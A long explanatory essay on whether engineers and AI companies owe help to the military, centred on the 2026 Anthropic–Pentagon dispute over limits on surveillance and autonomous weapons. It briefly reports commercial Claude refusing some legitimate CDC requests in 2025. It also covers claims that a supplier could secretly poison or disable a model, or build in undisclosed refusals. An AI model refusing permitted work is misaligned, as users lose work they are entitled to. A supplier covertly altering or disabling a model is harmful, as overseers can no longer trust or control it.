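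The history behind the first step is sound. In the late 1950s Fairchild, whose semiconductor division helped create Silicon Valley, built equipment for the CIA's spy satellites. For a time Santa Clara County produced all the US Navy's ballistic missiles. Google also owes a debt, because its founders developed their search engine at Stanford in a project that received money from the National Science Foundation and DARPA. In The Scholar's Stage's *Book Notes*, the critic Tanner Greer, who thought the book very poor, found little to dispute in its picture of an engineering elite that forgets what it owes.

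Showing that a benefit creates a duty is harder. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street. A man who has enjoyed listening from his window for months does not have to give up a day when his turn comes, because he never asked for the service. Most engineers likewise never asked for the American missile shield or the early internet. Karp and Zamiska could answer that the companies did more than passively benefit, since many took public money and all rely on American courts and armed forces. That makes a debt more plausible, but companies and engineers already pay taxes for those things, and Karp and Zamiska would need to show why taxes are not enough.

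A debt to a nation is also different from a debt to its armed forces. Karp and Zamiska quote a letter that President Roosevelt sent in November 1944 to Vannevar Bush, his chief organiser of wartime science. Roosevelt asked how the country could use the lessons of wartime research in peacetime, for purposes including public health and national welfare. An engineer who took that letter seriously might work on vaccines. Karp and Zamiska partly accept this, since they complain that Silicon Valley neglected medicine and education as well as defence. But then an engineer could meet the debt without building weapons.

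Palantir is also paid for its work, which people repaying a debt usually are not. In the summer of 2025 the US Army signed an agreement under which it could buy up to $10 billion of the company's software and services over ten years. Laleh Khalili wrote in the London Review of Books that the book "effectively serves as a sales brochure", and the Libertarian Institute's *A Palantir Manifesto* points out that Palantir built many of the systems it praises. The authors state their jobs openly, and their financial interest does not make them wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at any step from a general duty to the particular goods they sell.

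### Will the adversaries proceed?

In April 2026 Palantir posted *The Technological Republic, in brief*, a 22-point summary of the book. DW reported that the post set off a public argument. The fifth point is that adversaries will not pause for "theatrical debates" about AI weapons but "will proceed."

This resembles the inconsequence argument but is stronger. Dow's defenders said only that refusing would change nothing, while Karp and Zamiska say that refusing would leave Americans worse off because a hostile state will have the weapons. Chinese and Russian engineers will not stop military work just because Google's do, and a country without defences against drone swarms would be in real danger.

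An adversary's decision to build a weapon does not show that building the same one is the best response. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972 but secretly expanded its programme on a huge scale. The United States was still no worse off for lacking anthrax bombs, because it could deter an attack by other means. AI weapons are more useful in battle than anthrax, and some may have no substitute, but anyone who claims this has to argue it for each weapon.

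Governments can also be mistaken about what their adversaries are doing. Karp wants a new Manhattan Project for military AI, according to The Nation (2026). The argument that they were in a race with Germany had brought the scientists on the original project together, but it included no criterion for stopping. Nearly all of them stayed after Germany had dropped out of the race, although Joseph Rotblat left.

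Karp and Zamiska hope that the United States and its allies can remain as dominant in this century as in the last. According to an essay in Common Dreams, there is no reason to believe that predictions of permanent superiority in AI weapons will come true, or that such superiority would make the world safer. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years. If rivals catch up as quickly with AI, both sides will have the weapons and the security dilemma that comes with them. Karp and Zamiska also credit American power with "nearly a century" without a military conflict between great powers. That is an exaggeration, since the Second World War ended in 1945 and Chinese and American troops were fighting each other in Korea five years later.

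### The Marine's rifle

The most persuasive point in Palantir's summary is the seventh, that if a Marine wants a better rifle, the country should build one, and the same goes for software. The country can keep debating whether a war is right while it equips the people it has sent to fight. According to Econlib, soldiers in Afghanistan used Palantir's software to predict where roadside bombs would be. A person could oppose that war and still want those soldiers to come home uninjured.

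Starlink shows the risk of letting suppliers choose which military operations to support. If every company did so, a few executives could overrule an elected government in the middle of a war.

Equipment for protecting soldiers is a small part of what Palantir and its competitors sell. Software that finds bombs can also find people, and a government that knows it will get whatever it asks for has less reason to listen to the debate. H. D. Doan of Dow at least said that his company would stop if despots took power. Karp and Zamiska spend little time on that possibility in their book, and it came up almost at once. Ten days after Karp promoted the book on television by calling the West "obviously superior", President Trump berated Ukraine's president in the Oval Office. The lawyer Corbin Barthold wrote in *A Self-Important, Garbled Vision for the Future* (2025) that a year earlier the book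 might have read as a "self-serving but not unreasonable plea". He now thought that Karp and Zamiska had warned against taking security for granted while taking liberal government for granted themselves.

Greer objected instead that Karp and Zamiska, who want engineers to serve a national project, never say what the project is or what values it serves. This matters because they say the question is who will build AI weapons "and for what purpose". An engineer who asks Palantir about the purpose is likely to hear that voters will decide. That is a respectable answer in a working democracy, but it makes her duty depend on how well the democracy is working, which she has to judge for herself.

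According to the book, it was unclear whether the companies building large language models would allow military use, and many were hesitant or opposed. This premise was soon out of date, as four of those companies had Pentagon contracts within five months of the book's publication.

### Cloud computing and Gaza

An obligation to defend the United States is little guide to whether companies should sell to other countries, although Karp and Zamiska extend their argument to American allies. Palantir agreed in January 2024 to support the Israeli military's war effort. Larger companies were already supplying Israel with more ordinary technology.

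In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion Israeli government contract to provide cloud computing to ministries and other public bodies, including the military. Hundreds of their employees protested anonymously that autumn. Opposition grew after October 2023, when Hamas led an attack that killed about 1,200 people in Israel. Israel responded with a war that had killed more than 65,000 people in Gaza by September 2025, according to Gaza's health ministry. Google said Nimbus was not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence.

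In April 2024 Google employees protesting the Nimbus contract occupied offices in New York and California, including that of the head of the company's cloud business. Police arrested nine of them. Google dismissed 28 people that week and, by the protesters' count, about 50 in all. In 2018 it had given way to a petition against Maven. Nimbus was worth far more than Maven, and fewer employees joined the protest. Google had also cut 12,000 jobs in 2023, so engineers could no longer assume that the company was reluctant to lose them.

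Google may also have given up some of its freedom to respond. In October 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that the Nimbus agreement forbade Google and Amazon from restricting how Israeli bodies used their products, even if the use broke the companies' standard terms. If so, the companies were technically able to stop but had promised not to. On Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's scale, a contribution counts for less if the helper can reverse it. But a company's contribution should not count for less if the company agrees in advance not to reverse it and can foresee that the customer may be at war.

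Microsoft had made no such promise, so it could cut off an Israeli intelligence unit in September 2025 for breaking its terms. It had been slow to investigate. In May it announced that a review had found no evidence that Israel had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. Journalists found the unit's stored phone calls three months later. Microsoft also dismissed employees who disrupted its anniversary celebrations in April and others who occupied its president's office in August. Cutting off the unit the following month met part of their demands.

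Israel's right to defend itself after the attack does not justify recording the calls of a whole population, even though intercepted calls can help an army find hostages or the people holding them. The fact that Israel elects its government does little to justify it either, because the Palestinians whose calls the unit stored had no vote. Doan's appeal to American democracy and the argument about the Marine's rifle have the same weakness.

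### What people in the field think

Karp and Zamiska describe a generation of engineers who refuse military work. The available surveys give a less dramatic picture, though all of them are small.

In 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, published a survey of 160 AI professionals in American industry. Its title quotes two of their comments, one about "cool projects" and the other about a "murderous American war machine". Most respondents were positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects, and they were more willing when the project had a humanitarian use. The Google protesters therefore did not speak for most of the profession at the time. The survey predates the invasion of Ukraine and the release of ChatGPT, so it is better evidence about the years after Maven than about the present.

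In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed business leaders who decide whether their companies bid. They came from AI companies of different sizes, and he interviewed some of them about the reasons for their answers. He concluded that the industry sees the Pentagon as an attractive customer and that contract law and slow procurement are among the main obstacles. Bowne is a military officer, and executives with strong objections may not have volunteered to discuss defence contracts with him. If he is right, these obstacles kept away many firms that Karp and Zamiska would accuse of lacking conviction. Karp and Zamiska also attack the Pentagon's procurement rules, as the Review of Democracy's *America's Discontent with Democracy* (2025) notes.

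*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed computer science students in Canada and the United States, recruited through university departments and online forums. It received 129 usable responses, but its main results cover the 90 students who were in their fourth year or had just graduated. Of these, 48 per cent had no concern about the military using their labour, and 30 per cent were concerned or strongly concerned. Men were almost twice as likely as other respondents to be unconcerned. When students ranked the researchers' list of job considerations, pay came first and ethics came last.

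The researchers then told students who had ethical concerns how companies they had applied to had behaved. Only 55 per cent of those students said they were now less likely to apply. Many said someone else would take the job if they did not, and several were desperate for a job. Others thought it depended on the role, and one wrote that providing cloud services to the military would not put them off applying. Some American students agreed with Karp, and one said it would be an honour to serve the country through their work.

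Two-thirds of these 90 students were Canadian, and Abdalla and colleagues warn that the sample is too small to represent the field. Thirty per cent of the students were concerned about military use, but they guessed that only 17 per cent of people in their field were. This gap would matter a good deal if a larger study confirmed it, because a refusal does more when others join it, as thousands did at Google in 2018, and engineers who believe they are nearly alone are less likely to be the first to sign.

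## Suppliers' limits on military use: the disputes of 2026

Until early 2026, the Pentagon used Anthropic's AI under terms that allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's main product, Claude, since 2024. Claude is a large language model, a general-purpose program that writes, analyses and carries out tasks from written instructions. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, found that the Pentagon had not seen the restrictions as a security risk. It had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while they applied, after vetting the company for 18 months.

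### The Pentagon's ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed a wider deployment of Claude, and the Pentagon said that Anthropic would have to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, extended the demand to every supplier. Under a heading that included the words "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all Pentagon contracts for AI services.

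Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

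Amodei refused on 26 February. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He said the company would keep its restriction on fully autonomous weapons because today's AI was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets with no human involved, although such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He said it would also keep its restriction on mass domestic surveillance because such surveillance was incompatible with democratic values, even where the law permitted it. He offered Anthropic's help with the handover if the Pentagon preferred another supplier. He also noted that Hegseth's threats contradicted each other, since one was based on the company being a danger to national security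 and the other on Claude being essential to it.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and announced that no firm doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He made the formal designation on 3 March.

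Congress created these designations to let the government exclude suppliers whose products might let someone spy on or sabotage its systems. According to Amodei, the government had never before applied one to an American company.

### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Anthropic went to court on 9 March. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August.

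The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael warned that the company could disable Claude, or change its behaviour, in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it could do neither, and the government did not rebut it. Once the company hands a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot see what users type, alter the model or shut it down. The two restrictions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

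The government also argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version of Claude. Lin answered that many suppliers of military software could do the same through an update, and that the Pentagon tested every new model before using it. On the evidence, Anthropic differed from those suppliers only in having questioned the Pentagon and argued with it in public. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the law the Pentagon had relied on targeted covert sabotage, not open disagreement over a contract.

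The timing supported Lin's view that the designation was retaliatory. Hegseth announced it before Michael had written his risk assessment. The day after Hegseth made the designation formal, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. By April, White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity. These contacts are weaker evidence of retaliation than Lin suggested, because a government may want a product badly enough to deal with a firm it distrusts. Hegseth's order to contractors is harder to excuse. It would have barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude in its accounts department, and the government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised such a ban.

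Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, writing that it was free to choose its AI suppliers. She also rejected a claim that Trump's order had violated the separation of powers.

### The appeals court's ruling for the Pentagon

Hegseth had also used a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) can hear challenges to an exclusion under that act, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. On 25 September, two of the three judges ruled for the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

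| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to a product or system | Sabotage it, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Measures under review | The designation, Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors | The exclusion under the 2018 act |
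| Winner | Anthropic, on nearly every claim | The Pentagon |

Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws, and neither court can overrule the other. Appeals from Lin's court go to the Ninth Circuit in San Francisco. After similarly split preliminary rulings in the spring, MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that Anthropic could not win Pentagon contracts and that defence contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Contractors could still use it for other work, and other government agencies could remain customers. The later rulings have much the same effect.

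Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains how he read the act. He took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. On this reading, neither word requires a bad motive or secrecy. His reading therefore depended on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", and a company could be a supply-chain risk even if its reasons for restricting its product were honest.

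The majority also deferred to the Pentagon on national security more than Lin had. When the same court refused in April to suspend the exclusion, it weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained vital technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", which is true of every large language model. The government's lawyer gave a reason more specific to Anthropic, a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

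Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the act to stop "nefarious actors" who subvert systems by deception. She objected that under the majority's definitions, a contractor becomes a supply-chain risk if it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

The text gives each side some support. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, where the older law says "an adversary", which favours the majority. But "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, which suggests that Congress meant similar conduct. The majority's definition of "deny" is also broad. It would cover a software licence for 500 users, because the supplier declines to allow a 501st. The Pentagon would presumably never call that a security risk, but on this reading its restraint protects the supplier more than the words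 of the act do.

The difference in wording only partly explains the different rulings. Lin found that the government had violated the Constitution, while the D.C. Circuit majority held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits" set by the act or the Constitution. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower measure, which did not include the order to contractors or the government-wide ban, but both courts were considering largely the same dispute and the same memo.

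On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full D.C. Circuit, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words described a different kind of threat. The request was still undecided on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to grant it because that court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are few to base a forecast on.

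### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI for classified work. OpenAI said it shared the concerns about domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons and had written them into the contract. The extract it published allowed the Pentagon to use the AI for all lawful purposes, but barred the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control.

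The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban them. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive, though OpenAI said the contract held the military to the rules as they stood at the time. Even so, a fully autonomous weapon that met those rules would comply with OpenAI's contract, while Anthropic's terms would have forbidden it.

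After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause to their agreement stating that the military would not intentionally use the AI for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. This came close to what Anthropic had wanted, though the word "intentionally" still leaves room for searches that collect Americans' data while looking for someone else. The Pentagon's acceptance of the clause shows that it could tolerate some restriction on surveillance. In a message to his staff that the press obtained, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", though he was a competitor who had just lost the Pentagon as a customer.

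In April, Google signed a classified contract that allowed "any lawful government purpose", according to the technology news site The Information. The contract also said that the AI was not intended, and should not be used, for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gave Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. "Should not" is weaker than "will not", and without a veto Google may be able to do little if the military disagrees with it about what oversight is appropriate. Google had promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, but this contract only stated a preference about how the military used it.

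Until September, outsiders relied mostly on leaks and on what the companies chose to publish to learn what the contracts said. The Intercept then published contracts under the headline "AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal". The exact wording matters because words such as "intentionally" and "appropriate" can determine whether a use restriction forbids anything, and a company's summary may leave them out.

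Some employees resigned over their companies' military work, including researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics hardware. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation than they got. Other OpenAI and Google employees stayed in their jobs and filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' rival. Former service secretaries, retired senior officers and a group of Catholic moral theologians also filed in support of Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit's opinion lists only one outside brief for the government. Other suppliers had accepted Hegseth's terms, but many people who built military technology or had commanded its use did not think Anthropic's position threatened national security.

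### Is the technology ready?

Anthropic's case against fully autonomous weapons is about reliability. Suppose 10,000 vehicles use a road in a day and 100 of them are military. A model that classifies 99 per cent of each kind correctly will flag 99 military vehicles and 99 civilian ones, so half the vehicles hit by a weapon that attacked every flagged vehicle would be civilian. An officer who checked each flag could catch many of the mistakes, so the same model might be useful for advising officers even though it would be terrible for controlling a weapon without review.

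Soldiers also make mistakes, however, and some tasks are much easier than identifying targets on a road. A ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles rarely encounters a civilian object that looks like one. A restriction on all fully autonomous weapons does not distinguish between these tasks.

The Pentagon has a good reply to the reliability argument. It tests the models itself and knows far more than Anthropic about combat, so the company could report Claude's weaknesses and leave the decision to the military. American law treats defective equipment similarly. The *Boyle* ruling protects manufacturers that warn the government of known dangers.

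But warning the Pentagon does not protect the civilians on the road, who have not agreed to take the risk. An engineer who believes a weapon will often hit the wrong people has a reason to refuse the work even if the customer accepts the errors. David Parnas reached a similar conclusion in 1985 about missile-defence software that he thought nobody could trust.

Reliability can also improve. Amodei said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make these systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted. Perhaps a contract could have named the tests a model had to pass before the restriction lapsed. That would have left less to either side's judgement, although they would still have had to agree on the tests.

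### Surveillance and who speaks for a democracy

Better technology would make the surveillance problem worse. Amodei's example was that the American government can buy, without a warrant, detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations. Each record may reveal little, but AI can automatically combine them into a comprehensive picture of everyone's life, a task that once would have taken more analysts than any agency could employ.

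A Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). If so, the two restrictions would have ruled out very little that it wanted to do. Officials mainly objected to a supplier setting them. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said military authority belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

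This argument is serious because voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a programme, but nobody elected Amodei. If companies may set conditions in the name of democratic values, a future company head with different values might forbid the use of AI for nuclear deterrence or for helping an ally he dislikes. Elon Musk's decisions about Starlink in Ukraine had already shown how much could depend on one owner's opinion.

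The argument that suppliers should defer to elected governments is weaker for domestic surveillance than for most military decisions. A government's authority to decide for the public comes from elections, which work properly only if people can organise and criticise officials without those officials watching everything they do. A majority that chooses a war must still face the minority that opposed it at the next election, but a government that can track its opponents may not have to face them on equal terms. Winning an election is therefore a poor reason for demanding a supplier's help with mass surveillance of voters, though this does not make a company the right guardian of elections.

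### Restrictions that leave most military work alone

Other critics think Anthropic refused too little. The company was proud that the military used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Amodei called partly autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, "vital to the defense of democracy". Someone who believes a war is unjust will object to a supplier helping to plan it, even if a human approves each strike. Anthropic's terms did not restrict which wars the military could use Claude to fight.

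The surveillance restriction also protected only Americans, and Amodei said that Anthropic supported lawful foreign intelligence. An American agency that used Claude to search an entire foreign population's phone calls might not have broken Anthropic's terms. Microsoft, on whose servers an Israeli unit stored Palestinians' calls, had a broader rule against mass surveillance of civilians. Anthropic could reply that a government does particular damage to democracy when it spies on its own citizens. That is a reason to think domestic surveillance is worse, but it does not make mass surveillance of foreigners acceptable.

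A narrow restriction interferes less with an elected government's decisions but protects fewer people. A company that tried to satisfy these critics by approving each war separately would come much closer to the veto that Hegseth complained about.

### What "lawful" settles

An "any lawful use" clause has practical advantages. If an army had forty AI suppliers, each with its own list of forbidden uses, an officer might have to check forty policies before an operation. The law applies to every product, and soldiers already train in it. Still, armed forces can work within restrictions they know about in advance. Several NATO governments limited where and how their troops could fight in Afghanistan. Commanders complained about these limits but planned around them.

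The clause leaves open what the law means. Parnell said mass surveillance of Americans was illegal, and Amodei said some of it was currently legal. Both may have been right by their own definitions, because an official might not count buying location records as surveillance. Under the clause, the Pentagon's lawyers make that judgement first, often in secret, and a court may never review it. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a foreign-intelligence programme because the plaintiffs could not show that the government would intercept their communications.

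Law can also lag behind technology. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to stop agencies from buying Americans' data without a court order, but the Senate never voted on it. No treaty deals specifically with fully autonomous weapons, although the general rules on sparing civilians apply to them. In 1983, a Dutch company sold Iraq a mustard-gas ingredient that was already dangerous but not yet on a control list.

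A supplier can reasonably treat the law as a minimum. The claim that it should never ask for more is much stronger, and companies don't accept it in other settings. An arms maker, for example, may lawfully decline an order that its government would have licensed. The Pentagon is entitled to prefer suppliers who ask for nothing beyond the law, but that doesn't mean the others are doing anything wrong.

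### Declining a use and controlling the buyer

The Pentagon described Anthropic's terms as a veto, while Anthropic called them limits on what it was willing to sell. One way to tell a veto from a limit on sales is to ask what the buyer can still do after the supplier refuses. If Dow had refused to make napalm, the air force could have ordered it from another company, so Dow would have controlled only its own production. When Musk refused to activate Starlink near Crimea during a Ukrainian attack, Ukraine had no time to find another network, so his refusal helped decide the outcome of the operation.

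Anthropic's terms were closer to Dow's position. The Pentagon knew about both restrictions before it used Claude, had accepted them for nearly two years and, by Hegseth's own account, had many other suppliers to choose from. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or switch off the models. It offered to keep supplying Claude during a handover so no operation would be interrupted.

Two incidents give the Pentagon's description some support. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The record before Lin does not show what the executive's concern was, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

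Allowing exceptions by telephone is more flexible than a flat ban, and Anthropic may have meant it as a concession, but it makes a commander in battle depend on whoever answers the company's phone. A flat ban, known in advance, gives the company less power over events. If exceptions are necessary, it would be better to write them into the contract before the fighting starts.

The argument about unelected executives is much stronger when only one company can make a product, because its refusal may determine whether the military can do something at all. When there are several suppliers, one company's refusal controls very little, but it may also protect very few people, because another company can step in, as OpenAI did within hours. A supplier therefore cannot easily claim both that its refusal leaves the military free to act and that it will prevent the harm.

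Declining to buy from a supplier is also different from controlling it. A Lawfare analysis conceded that, from the government's point of view, there were some concerning questions about Claude's reliability as a vendor product. An army may sensibly avoid software from a company that objects to some of the army's plans, but ending the contract would have dealt with most of that concern. The government tried to control what Anthropic did elsewhere by ordering contractors to stop all business with it, and what it agreed to sell by threatening to compel it to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms.

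### When the supplier keeps sending new versions

Each time a company updates a product, it decides again to supply it, as it does each day it runs a cloud service, and it makes that decision knowing whatever it has learned since the last one. If Anthropic read credible reports that soldiers were using Claude to choose targets without supervision, it would bear more responsibility for providing the next model than it bore for providing the first.

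The word "updatable" covers different arrangements. Claude Gov does not change once the Pentagon has installed it. Anthropic has to train a replacement, and the Pentagon decides whether to test and adopt it. Anthropic can therefore withhold future help but cannot take back what it has supplied. OpenAI said that its models would run in the cloud, that it would control the safety filters, and that staff with security clearances would be involved. If so, OpenAI has more power than Anthropic had to notice and stop a forbidden use, and more responsibility if it fails to. It is strange that the Pentagon accused Anthropic of seeking an operational veto and then turned to a supplier with more technical control.

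The government also has reason to worry about updates. One argument at the May hearing, Axios reported, was that AI would be totally different in three months, so a military that wants the best models has to keep returning to its suppliers. A company could build its moral views into the next version, which might then refuse an order that its predecessor would have followed. Something like this happened by accident in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A company that plans to make a military model refuse certain tasks should tell the customer before delivery. Undisclosed limits would put soldiers in danger and justify much of what Michael wrote in his memo.

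### Laws or public models instead of contracts

Some opponents of mass surveillance object to relying on Anthropic's contracts to prevent it. A use restriction binds only one company's customers and can be dropped in the next negotiation, and the people it protects may never see it or be able to enforce it. A law against buying Americans' data without a warrant would apply to every agency, whichever company's model it used. Congress could also decide how much human control autonomous weapons must have, which would address the Pentagon's complaint that unelected executives were making the rules.

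Legislation is the better way to settle both questions permanently, but it is little help to a supplier that has to answer by five o'clock on Friday. Until Congress votes, a supplier that accepts the clause leaves the decision to the Pentagon, and one that refuses keeps at least part of it. Hegseth's clause came from a memo, so Anthropic was resisting a department's purchasing policy rather than a law.

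Others want the government to build its own models, much as Clement Attlee proposed a core of state arms factories in the 1930s. The military would then no longer depend on companies that can change their terms. But this would be expensive, and the government would have to compete for engineers with some of the richest companies in the world. It would also remove outside suppliers, who are among the few outsiders in a position to object. Objections might then have to come from the government's own engineers, who could resign, as Joseph Rotblat did from the Manhattan Project, but could not offer the Pentagon the same model on different terms.
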